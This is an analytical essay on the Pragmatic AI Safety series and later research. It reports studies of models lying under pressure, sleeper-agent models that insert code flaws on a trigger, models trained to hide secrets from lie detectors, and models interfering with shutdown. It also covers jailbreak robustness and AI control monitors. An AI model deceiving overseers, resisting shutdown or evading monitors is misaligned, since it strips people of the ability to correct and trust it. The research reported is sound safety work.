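In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible alignment strategies involved people evaluating an AI's actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and training it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge consequences and an AI might turn on them too quickly for anyone to correct it. But he thought researchers could study these problems better once the basic method worked. He also warned against treating every advance in RLHF as progress on alignment.

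Part of his defence was that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, because developers could get similar results by training a model to imitate good answers. He expected RLHF to matter more in future, but by then other people would have been more likely to develop it anyway. For instance, he doubted that ChatGPT depended on safety researchers' early work on RLHF. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good without that work.

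Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disputed both claims. One reader pointed out that Schulman also cared about safety, so his interest did not show that people without that motive would have developed the method. The reader also thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

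OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano called the difference between them modest, since he had seen comparisons in which the second was better, but not by much. Another commenter thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and easy to use. Someone else, who had tested text-davinci-002 in dialogue, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. None of this isolates the effect of RLHF, because the two models may also have learned from different data.

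The reader guessed that the world was investing $200 billion to $500 billion a year in AI, broadly defined, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The reader thought the harm was greater, because much of the new money would go directly towards artificial general intelligence and there was a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

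More evidence for the reader's side soon followed. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Microsoft then released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile conversations. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the reader took this as a sign that imitation was not good enough for a commercial product. The guess may have been wrong, and the comparison with ChatGPT is weak evidence about RLHF because Sydney was a rushed product from a different company.

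RLHF became standard, and developers later used other kinds of reinforcement learning to make models reason. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's view that a method for satisfying users would also make AI more useful, but it does not show how much later the same products would have appeared without the early safety research. A delay of a few weeks would not by itself show whether the research was worthwhile, because Christiano's formula also depends on how much safety the research produced.

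Woodside, writing on the EA Forum as TW123, suggested avoiding part of the dispute by judging a company's work on two questions instead of asking whether it was really alignment or capabilities. The first was whether the work was likely to reduce existential risk, taking into account any effect on the speed of AI development. The second was whether the market, governments and other outside forces already gave people enough reason to do it. By this test, RLHF was a much better cause in 2017 than after ChatGPT, when every competitor had a commercial reason to work on it.

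### A score for capabilities

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues applied the rule about measurement to safety benchmarks. Hendrycks, a co-author, had the idea for the paper. They defined safetywashing as presenting improved capabilities as improved safety, and looked for benchmarks that made this easy.

The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. After putting the tests on the same scale, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

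The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

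| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG on HarmBench | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
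| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely measured capabilities. Scores on some benchmarks had a negative correlation with capabilities, meaning that more capable models did worse on safety. These models generally knew more about biological weapons, for instance, and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

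The results support the series' complaint about preferences. In MT-Bench, an AI model grades conversations in a way designed to match human preferences, and in LMSYS Chatbot Arena, people vote directly for the answer they like better. Both rose with capabilities, the second with a correlation of 62.1%. They also support the decision to separate calibration from truthfulness, provided that researchers use the right measure. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, mixes calibration with accuracy. In a simple version for a model that always has confidence c and is right with probability p, it is

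Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

and lower is better. The first term measures poor calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 95% confident and right only 80% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1825. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

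The results for Hendrycks's own work were mixed. He had proposed machine ethics as an alternative to learning preferences, but ETHICS, a benchmark he created with colleagues, tracked capabilities more closely than MT-Bench did. Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is moral, whereas MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. In vision, two measures that both go by the name "robustness" gave very different results. Resistance to deliberately altered images had a correlation of −41.8% with accuracy, much as Hendrycks had told Christiano, while performance on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult photographs that Hendrycks had also helped create, had a correlation of 97.9%.

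Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments for and against the safety value of several research areas, then showed that such arguments are a poor guide to how safety benchmarks correlate with capabilities. This is the paper's best argument for measurement. They asked the creators of new safety benchmarks to report this correlation, and preferably to design benchmarks where it is low. They did not trust researchers to keep using a flawed benchmark carefully. For example, the creators of the bias test BBQ had included unambiguous questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones that measure bias, but Google DeepMind had reported the unambiguous score as evidence of safety. That score's correlation with capabilities was 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous questions.

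### How far to trust the correlations

The sample was small. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 70%, and many of these models came from the same families, so they were not fully independent. Figures near the boundary between high and low correlation are therefore less reliable than the very high and very low ones.

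A correlation also does not show that greater capabilities made the models safer. A company that can afford to train a large model may spend more on safety training too, so its model could score higher on both without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues found similar correlations when they replaced the capabilities score with the amount of computing used in training, but this does not rule out the same explanation, because wealthy companies can also afford more computing.

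The opposite mistake is to treat a low correlation as a sign of quality. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is little evidence of whether a benchmark is good.

Ren and colleagues judge scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, too harshly for the evidence. They tested models on QuALITY and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and found that capable models did better, as one would expect on any exam. Oversight experiments use such questions to test whether a less knowledgeable judge can get the right answer with help from a stronger model that may be mistaken or dishonest. The useful result is how much the help improves the judge's decisions, which the model's own exam score does not measure. Ren and colleagues have a stronger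 case when they complain that oversight researchers often end up reporting better answers to mathematics questions.

Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to machine learning safety research. Their data show that people are bad at guessing what a benchmark measures. But if an alignment benchmark mostly measures capabilities, the problem theorists worried about may still exist, unmeasured. They make nearly the same point about preference benchmarks, which they say would miss any dangerous cases that persist in more capable models.

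In 2022, the main reason to avoid safety work that tracks capabilities was that it might speed up AI. By 2024, Ren and colleagues also worried that such work could be wasted, since larger models would probably solve some of these problems without help. They advised researchers to concentrate on flaws that persist or get worse as models grow. This advice holds even if Christiano was right that safety research hardly affects the speed of AI progress. It is less useful when a property improves with scale but not soon enough, because a model could become dangerous before it became reliable.

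Later benchmark results suggest that safety has several parts, not all of which change with model size. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three separate factors, which would be hard to explain if every safety test measured general ability. In the aiXamine comparison, safety training mattered more than size. But safety researchers do not always check whether their work makes AI more capable, the side effect that worried Hendrycks and Woodside. Chen and colleagues, for instance, tested general ability to catch losses rather than gains.

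### Speeding up the useful capabilities

In 2025 and 2026 some safety researchers proposed improving certain capabilities on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny considered how people might hand safety research over to AI systems. The systems would have to be trustworthy and good at both AI research and messy conceptual questions. The handover would be safer if the systems were not much more capable than necessary, so Greenblatt and Stastny suggested speeding up the development of skills that safety research needs without pushing general capabilities too far. Wei Dai, another forum writer, wanted AI systems with better strategic judgment, which might help people arrange a pause in AI development. He warned that this could also make things worse.

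The idea has a precedent in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper, which recommended building AI systems that could do moral philosophy or help political leaders make better decisions. But they wanted researchers to use existing capabilities for the moral philosophy, without improving models' general ability to do research or find the truth. They called the work on decision-making tentative because its externalities might prove hard to avoid.

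In 2026 a LessWrong writer argued that deliberately speeding up AI's safety research skills was a bad bet. AI systems were poor at safety research partly because they reasoned badly about messy questions and were unreliable when nobody could check the answer, and the same weaknesses held back their work on capabilities. Even a narrow technique might have wider effects. Asking a model to "think step by step" had seemed a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped inspire later reasoning models. The writer also thought trust was the greater obstacle. People could not safely hand research to a brilliant AI that might be deceiving them, so it made more sense to work on alignment directly.

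Some safety work also depends more on time than on intelligence. Suppose researchers have 36 months before AI becomes dangerous, and better AI assistants would bring that date forward by one month. If the assistants made the researchers 5% more productive, they would get 35 × 1.05 = 36.75 months' worth of work done, slightly more than the 36 they would have managed without them. But people trying to pass a law or negotiate a treaty might work no faster with the assistants, and would then lose a month.

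A researcher working on making models better at philosophy replied that the skills were easier to separate than this suggested. One of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at discussing ethics in Ainu without making it much better at ethics in general. Similarly, someone could train a model on recordings of philosophers' discussions. Capabilities researchers had often told this researcher that such data was too far from their models' tasks to help much. AI companies were already working so hard on coding and AI research that a small outside project was unlikely to add anything there.

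The same researcher was more worried about skills that would help an AI seize power but that companies had little reason to train, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control it. Almost nobody else was working on these skills, so a small project could advance them a lot. Neglect is usually a reason to take on a safety project, but here it would make the side effects worse.

Another commenter doubted that a model with a human philosopher's level of reasoning would discover the next major network design. The LessWrong writer was still nervous about improving creativity and judgment in general, but saw a reason to reconsider if there were examples of a narrow skill improving without a method that others could apply more widely. Researchers could look for such examples much as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised, by training a model on philosophy and then testing it on both philosophy and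 AI research. They would also have to try the same training method on other subjects, because even a technique that leaves one model's general abilities unchanged can help a competitor improve those of another.

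## Which research problems did the series recommend, and how have they fared?

A rule against speeding up AI can work only if researchers still have enough problems to work on. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside listed 12 problems that they thought machine learning researchers could tackle without speeding up AI much. They wrote the list partly to answer the complaint that AI safety had few such problems.

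For each problem, the series explained the connection to existential risk and described existing work and what much more advanced work might achieve. It considered whether general progress in AI would help with the problem and whether work on the problem would speed up general progress. It also listed criticisms, without necessarily endorsing all of them. It rated each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how few people were working on it) and tractability (how easily researchers could make progress).

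| Group | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
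| Monitoring | Trojan horse models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Machine learning for better decisions by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the 12 problems got the top mark for importance, so the ratings differ mostly in the other two columns. Hendrycks and Woodside left three more areas unrated because they were not yet concrete or coherent enough.

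### Honest AI

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted models to assert only what they believe, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. They mentioned a forthcoming paper that had found separate clusters of true and false statements inside language models. This was probably *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which came out that December.

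Burns and colleagues took a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave it to a model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the model's internal activity each time. Then they trained a probe, a very small classifier, to turn that activity into two probabilities: p₁, that the "Yes" version is true, and p₂, that the "No" version is. Nobody told the probe any correct answers. It learned by making this quantity as small as possible:

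[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is large when the two probabilities do not add up to one, and the second is large when the probe does not clearly favor either version. A probe that gives both versions 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01.

Across five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with several wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe seemed to find knowledge in the model even when the model's output didn't reflect it.

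A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula does not favour truth over other properties. A probe that gives the probabilities 1 and 0 when a question has some arbitrary property, and 0 and 1 when it does not, makes both terms zero, which is a perfect score. To test this in practice, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance level, 50%, and many had learned to sort the prompts by the random word. When the prompts included the opinion of a fictional reviewer called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

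For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, including Hendrycks, measured honesty from models' answers. They first asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something else, such as writing publicity for a client. They counted a lie if the model contradicted its own belief, whether or not that belief was correct. Of the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 87.3%) but lower honesty scores (−59.9%), which supports the fifth post's claim that honesty does not come with general progress. In a forum summary, the researchers reported that telling models to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and that adjusting their internal activity improved it by about 14%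 in some cases.

Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, the best ones avoid lying about 96% of the time. But this score counts evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief as not lying, and these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model that scores 96% may be plainly honest in only 61% to 71% of cases. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* criticises this way of scoring and warns that a smart enough model could recognise a test and pretend to be honest. The improvement still suggests that developers can train models to lie less, as Ren and colleagues expected when they attributed differences in honesty mainly to design and fine-tuning.

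Detecting whether a particular answer is a lie has proved harder. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four lie detectors. When they instructed models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One treated its user as a woman, using feminine endings when it translated her sentences into French, but said it didn't know her gender when she asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. For the three detectors that used internal activity or the probabilities of possible answers, the median fell from 81–85% on instructed lies to 50–65% on trained ones.

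An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 82%, but the study used models whose secrets showed up in that reasoning, and newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools. They also found an error in the code for a well-known 2025 probe. Its makers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers, but it caught 73.2% after the error was corrected.

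*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026) found much the same problem as Farquhar and colleagues. It studied cases in which models falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The detectors mostly responded to the words of a denial, such as "I do not know", whether or not the denial was true. At cutoffs that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors it compared caught half of the lies on any model.

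Hendrycks and Woodside anticipated much of this. They predicted that honesty would soon be less neglected, and they listed criticisms, including that existing tools were very fragile and that researchers studied lies they had goaded models into telling. Benchmarks such as *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests tool-using agents under pressure, are meant to provide more realistic conditions.

### Power-averseness

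A power-averse model avoids gaining more power than its task requires. Hendrycks and Woodside were developing ways to penalize and limit models' power when they wrote the list, and they knew of almost nobody else trying to build such models. They expected general progress in AI to make the problem worse, because seeking power works better for more capable agents.

Hendrycks and others published the first large test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It consists of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes, labelled to show which choices are unethical or increase the player's power. Power here means the sum of physical energy, money, influence over other characters' wellbeing, and social influence.

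The benchmark's creators also tried an "artificial conscience", an idea from the fifth post. A reinforcement learning agent estimates the value Q of each action, meaning the reward it expects to lead to. A separate classifier judges how harmful the action is, and during training

adjusted value = Q − λ if the harm score is above a threshold, and Q otherwise.

A larger λ makes the agent more reluctant to do harm. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared this with steering an agent after training. They combined the agent's action probabilities with those from an ethical classifier, giving the classifier a weight α between 0 and 1. The table shows averages over ten games, with power and ethical violations scaled so that a random agent scores 100.

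| Agent | Game points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for reward | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |

The conscience removed about 90% of the extra power that the reward-trained agent gained over random play, and lowered its score by only 7%. Steering reduced power further but lowered the score by about half or more. Its advantage is that it requires no retraining. Mujtaba and colleagues showed that they could also use steering in reverse, to undo ethical training.

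In these games, experts and crowdworkers had labelled the choices that bring power, which nobody has done for the real world. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested language models on a more realistic job, looking after a computer system, and an AI judge flagged power-seeking in only 1.82% of cases. Even that may be too high, since people who checked a sample considered 11 of the 51 flagged cases harmless. To check that the test could detect power-seeking, the researchers told one model to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. But an agent that openly follows such an order is much easier to catch than one that hides its actions.

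Tests of shutdown are less reassuring. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models unfinished tasks along with a mechanism that could shut them down, and some models interfered with the mechanism, according to a summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). That paper's own experiment tries to make a small model more willing to accept shutdown. The paper warns that choosing to keep running does not show that a model has a goal of self-preservation, since it might simply be trying to finish its task.

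The fifth post includes the criticism that attempts to make an AI averse to power must fail because power is useful for almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes a similar step in the argument about shutdown. It argues that even if self-preservation is useful for many goals, further premises are needed to conclude that an AI would resist shutdown so strongly that people could not stop it.

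By late 2026, more than a handful of people were studying power-seeking. New evaluations included *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of an agent's work into shutdown tests, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how often agents pursue instrumental behaviours. But most of this research measures power-seeking, while Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to remove it. They also asked which military would want a weapon that avoided power if its rivals did not accept the same limit, a problem that better training methods cannot solve.

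### Adversarial robustness

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that adversarial robustness had no economically feasible scaling law, meaning that no affordable increase in data or computing would reliably make models harder to fool. Even on handwritten digits, no model was as robust as a person. They recommended working on images because the strongest attacks were much weaker on text. Those attacks use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output.

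Researchers soon developed automated gradient-based attacks on language models too, and jailbreaks became a practical problem for companies with chatbots. Hendrycks and Woodside worried mainly about one AI exploiting mistakes in another AI's model of human values, but most later work on attacks against language models has concerned people trying to get dangerous help from them.

Models now refuse most openly harmful requests. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page marks the test as saturated for plainly worded requests. The original benchmark also disguised requests using 16 attack methods, and making models withstand such attacks is harder. Developers have added separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that many attacks worked less often when its reasoning models had more computing time to respond, although some still got through. Developers can now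 use extra computing to make models somewhat more robust, but they need it each time someone uses the model.

General progress in AI has not solved the problem, much as Hendrycks and Woodside expected. The forum post *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI began ranking four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker can choose whichever model is cheapest to break, so one company's good safeguards do little if a similarly capable model has poor ones.

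### Machine learning for cyberdefence

Cyberdefence was the only problem with three dots for tractability. An aligned AI is little help if someone can hack it, and thieves could pass a powerful model to reckless people. Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that cyberattacks could start wars in which countries would rush to build dangerous AI. They wanted clearly defensive research, such as detecting malicious programs and intruders. They advised against building automated penetration testers, which look for ways to break into a system.

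The series was right that automated cyberdefence was a tractable research problem. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA finished in 2025, automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 real ones.

Attackers benefited from the same progress. In 2023, the best models could manage apprentice-level cyber tasks, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic reported that criminals had used its coding tool to automate 80% to 90% of the work in some attacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

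Defensive research has therefore been hard to separate from offensive research. Hendrycks and Woodside listed automatically finding and patching flaws among the existing defensive work, but attackers can use the same methods to find flaws without fixing them. Much of the ability to find flaws also came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so avoiding offensive research projects would not have prevented it. Defenders can still gain an advantage if they get a new model first and repair their software before attackers have anything similar. This depends on how developers release models and how quickly people install updates, neither of which the post discusses. The post rated the importance of this area at two dots, which now looks low.

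### Machine ethics and the moral parliament

For moral decision-making, Hendrycks and Woodside proposed machine ethics, in which models learn about goods such as knowledge and friendship and about duties such as keeping promises. They expected models trained this way to handle unfamiliar situations better than models that learn people's preferences, with less effect on general capabilities. Because robustness is hard to achieve everywhere, they wanted researchers to concentrate on a limited area where mistakes would be especially serious.

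Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, so an AI that follows a single theory might leave out something important. The moral parliament, an idea from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, gives each theory influence in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Suppose an AI gives 40% credence to a theory that recommends telling a patient a comforting lie, and 35% and 25% to two theories that forbid it. The AI would lie if it followed only the most likely theory, but a vote weighted by credence would favor telling the truth by 60 to 40.

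Hendrycks and Woodside imagined other AI agents submitting their decisions to such a parliament, which would include the ethical beliefs of many people. It could restrain a rogue agent faster than a person could, and request human help in uncertain cases. They also expected it to be harder to exploit than any single ethical theory, though they did not think it would solve every problem.

The Pragmatic AI Safety series lists several criticisms of machine ethics. Few machine learning researchers have studied moral philosophy, so poor work might become influential. Some people think models should learn what humans actually do, or that moral philosophy is too unsettled to hand over to a machine. Others fear that people would lose some of their role in moral decisions, or that the word "ethics" would put off technical researchers.

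People have built small versions of the parliament. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman had done so before the series appeared, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They let moral theories vote on an agent's actions in simple games based on the trolley problem, where saving several people means sacrificing one. They used voting because theories measure value on different scales, so if an agent averages the scores, a theory that uses large numbers can outweigh the rest. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a tool that lets people see how a parliament of several moral outlooks might divide a charitable budget. Neither this tool nor the 2021 work controls a deployed AI system.

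The wider idea of teaching explicit principles did better. A few months after the series, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model uses a written set of principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic has used the method to train its models. A constitution can mention many values, but it usually leaves the model to balance them rather than assigning votes to moral theories. Developers still train models on people's preferences, a practice machine ethics was meant to replace.

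### The remaining problems

Hendrycks and Woodside saw anomaly detection as the basis for AI watchdogs. They wanted detectors that would flag unfamiliar hazards early, but admitted that a warning would be useless if nobody could stop the AI. Developers now monitor AI agents, but mostly look for known kinds of bad behaviour.

Interpretable uncertainty means that a model gives confidence levels people can understand and trust. For its risk index, the Center for AI Safety now tests leading models for overconfidence on difficult academic questions. The index also includes MASK, MACHIAVELLI and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, so four of its six tests correspond to problems from the 2022 list.

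A Trojan horse model behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger. Researchers had mainly studied image classifiers, where the trigger caused a wrong label. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Hendrycks and Woodside had acknowledged that an AI's own deception might look quite different inside the network from a trigger people had planted, and that objection still applies.

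Pragmatic AI Safety gave transparency, or making a model's workings understandable, its longest list of criticisms and one dot for tractability. Researchers have since explained parts of large models, but the leading teams no longer hope for a complete explanation.

According to the post, nobody was working on automated moral philosophy in 2022. It still seems neglected, though a few researchers now try to make models better at philosophy. The post also recommended work on helping leaders make decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues released a forecasting benchmark within weeks, but better forecasts help only if leaders use them.

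Cooperative AI aims to help AI systems work with people and each other. The series gave it three dots for neglectedness, but a commenter pointed out that Google Scholar indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. The rating is easier to defend if it covers only work aimed at existential risk. More recent studies include *Human Values Matter* (2026), which looks for cooperation, power-seeking and flattery in simulated communities of language-model agents.

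Proxy gaming, which includes reward hacking, has become the most prominent of the three unrated areas. Hendrycks and Woodside had thought it might one day become a distinct area. The second area was regulating the goals that arise inside a system, which they thought had to wait for more capable AI. The third was avoiding irreversible actions, where they worried that an AI told to keep its options open might seek power.

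### What the list left out

The neglectedness ratings went out of date fastest. Honesty, power-seeking and cyberdefence each had three dots but now attract substantial research, while moral parliaments and automated philosophy apparently still do not. The tractability ratings have lasted better, though honest AI has a single two-dot rating even though training models to lie less has gone fairly well and detecting their lies has not.

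Hendrycks and Woodside did not claim their list was complete. They restricted it to experimental machine learning research with few capabilities externalities, which excluded RLHF and made scalable oversight an unlikely recommendation. The list also did not cover company safety frameworks, in which developers say what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks rely on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Outside groups, including the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), also examine the frameworks.

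Hendrycks and Woodside mentioned that a model's intentions might be readable in its train of thought, but only as a reason research on Trojans might be unnecessary. After reasoning models appeared, developers came to rely heavily on monitoring written reasoning, and researchers began to study how to keep it readable.

The list also lacked AI control, which Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues set out in late 2023. Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to deceive them and look for ways to use it safely anyway, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check its work and send suspicious cases to a person. Control fits the series' principles unusually well because it uses overlapping safeguards, makes an attack riskier for the AI and can produce measurable results without making models more capable. In 2022, though, few AI agents were capable enough to need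 it.

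## How did alignment researchers receive the series?

Forum readers gave the series a fair number of votes but very few replies. Some of the closest readings came from newcomers. Hendrycks assigned two of the posts as reading for a training programme, and an engineer reviewed an online course that Hendrycks had built with Woodside's help around many of the same ideas.

### Votes and comments

On LessWrong, where a post's karma is the total of its votes, the introduction reached 80 points, the second post 163, the third 58, the fourth 51 and the fifth 61. About two fifths of the series' karma therefore went to the second post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, which describes how machine learning researchers work and contains little about safety. A reader could find that post useful without accepting any of the programme.

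The posts scored well by LessWrong's standards. Among 50 consecutive posts on the site from 5 to 9 May 2022, the series' second post ranked second by score and its introduction fifth, while the median score was about 15 points. Even the fourth post, with 51 points, would have ranked twelfth in that group.

There were far fewer comments. The table compares the first three posts with four other AI safety posts from the first half of May: Vael Gates's transcripts of interviews with AI researchers, Buck Shlegeris's case for studying language models from the outside, a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, and a long analysis of how interpretability might help with alignment.

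| Post | Karma | Comments | Minutes to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series, first post | 80 | 3 | 6 |
| Series, second post | 163 | 8 | 35 |
| Series, third post | 58 | 3 | 21 |
| Gates's interviews | 170 | 9 | 2 |
| Shlegeris on language models | 126 | 20 | 3 |
| Carlsmith's talk | 20 | 1 | 29 |
| Interpretability analysis | 58 | 0 | 59 |

Long or informative posts fairly often collected votes without starting a discussion. People commented more readily on things they had experience with. A question about how to live with the risk of long Covid got only 19 points but 34 comments.

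*AGI Ruin* is an exception. It takes 36 minutes to read, one minute more than the second post of the series, and has 713 comments. The second post has eight, and at least three of those are from the exchange between Morgan Rogers and Woodside.

Karma is weak evidence of what alignment researchers thought. LessWrong weights votes by the voter's standing, so a strong vote from a very established member can add ten points or more, while a new member's ordinary vote adds one. Eighty points might come from dozens of people or fewer than ten. The total also doesn't show whether the voters worked on alignment, or whether they agreed with a post or just thought others should read it.

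The public comments also don't include private feedback. In the introduction, Hendrycks and Woodside thanked 11 people for feedback on the series, including Neel Nanda and Jacob Steinhardt. Those readers had a chance to object before the series appeared on the forums.

### What the commenters said

The most welcoming reply to the third post came from an EA Forum member who had written about using complexity science to improve institutions. They called complex systems a useful and under-explored perspective on AI safety, and particularly liked the suggestion that complex-systems research had anticipated mesa-optimisation. They also asked how the authors would model the governance of advanced AI, including races between developers, which was a sensible question because the post lists competition as a factor but does not model it.

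Others shared the series' aims but disputed a particular argument, as the interpretability researcher did with the comparison to a financial portfolio. One reader objected to using RSA encryption as an example of security without proof, because proofs work well in cryptography. Woodside, replying as ThomasW, agreed about cryptography but pointed out that RSA's security rests on the assumption that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, which people accept because many have tried and failed. He added that encryption is only part of information security, since a proof about an algorithm does not stop someone from stealing the key.

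A second reader noticed that the fifth post left out theoretical work on the problems it listed. Woodside answered that the series was about empirical approaches and that the post was already long. But he suggested that the forthcoming paper by Burns and colleagues could count as an experimental attempt at something like "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem alignment theorists had posed about getting an AI to report what it knows.

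The series stated some claims more confidently than its evidence justified. The third post states flatly that most top AI researchers were not sympathetic to safety. When someone questioned a similar claim and cited a 2016 survey, ThomasW replied that the claim rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the field. He thought surveys often missed how people felt about a research area. He also noted that more than 60% of those surveyed had rated an alignment problem described by Stuart Russell as a low concern at the time. Hendrycks knew many machine learning researchers, so his impression is some evidence, but readers could not check it.

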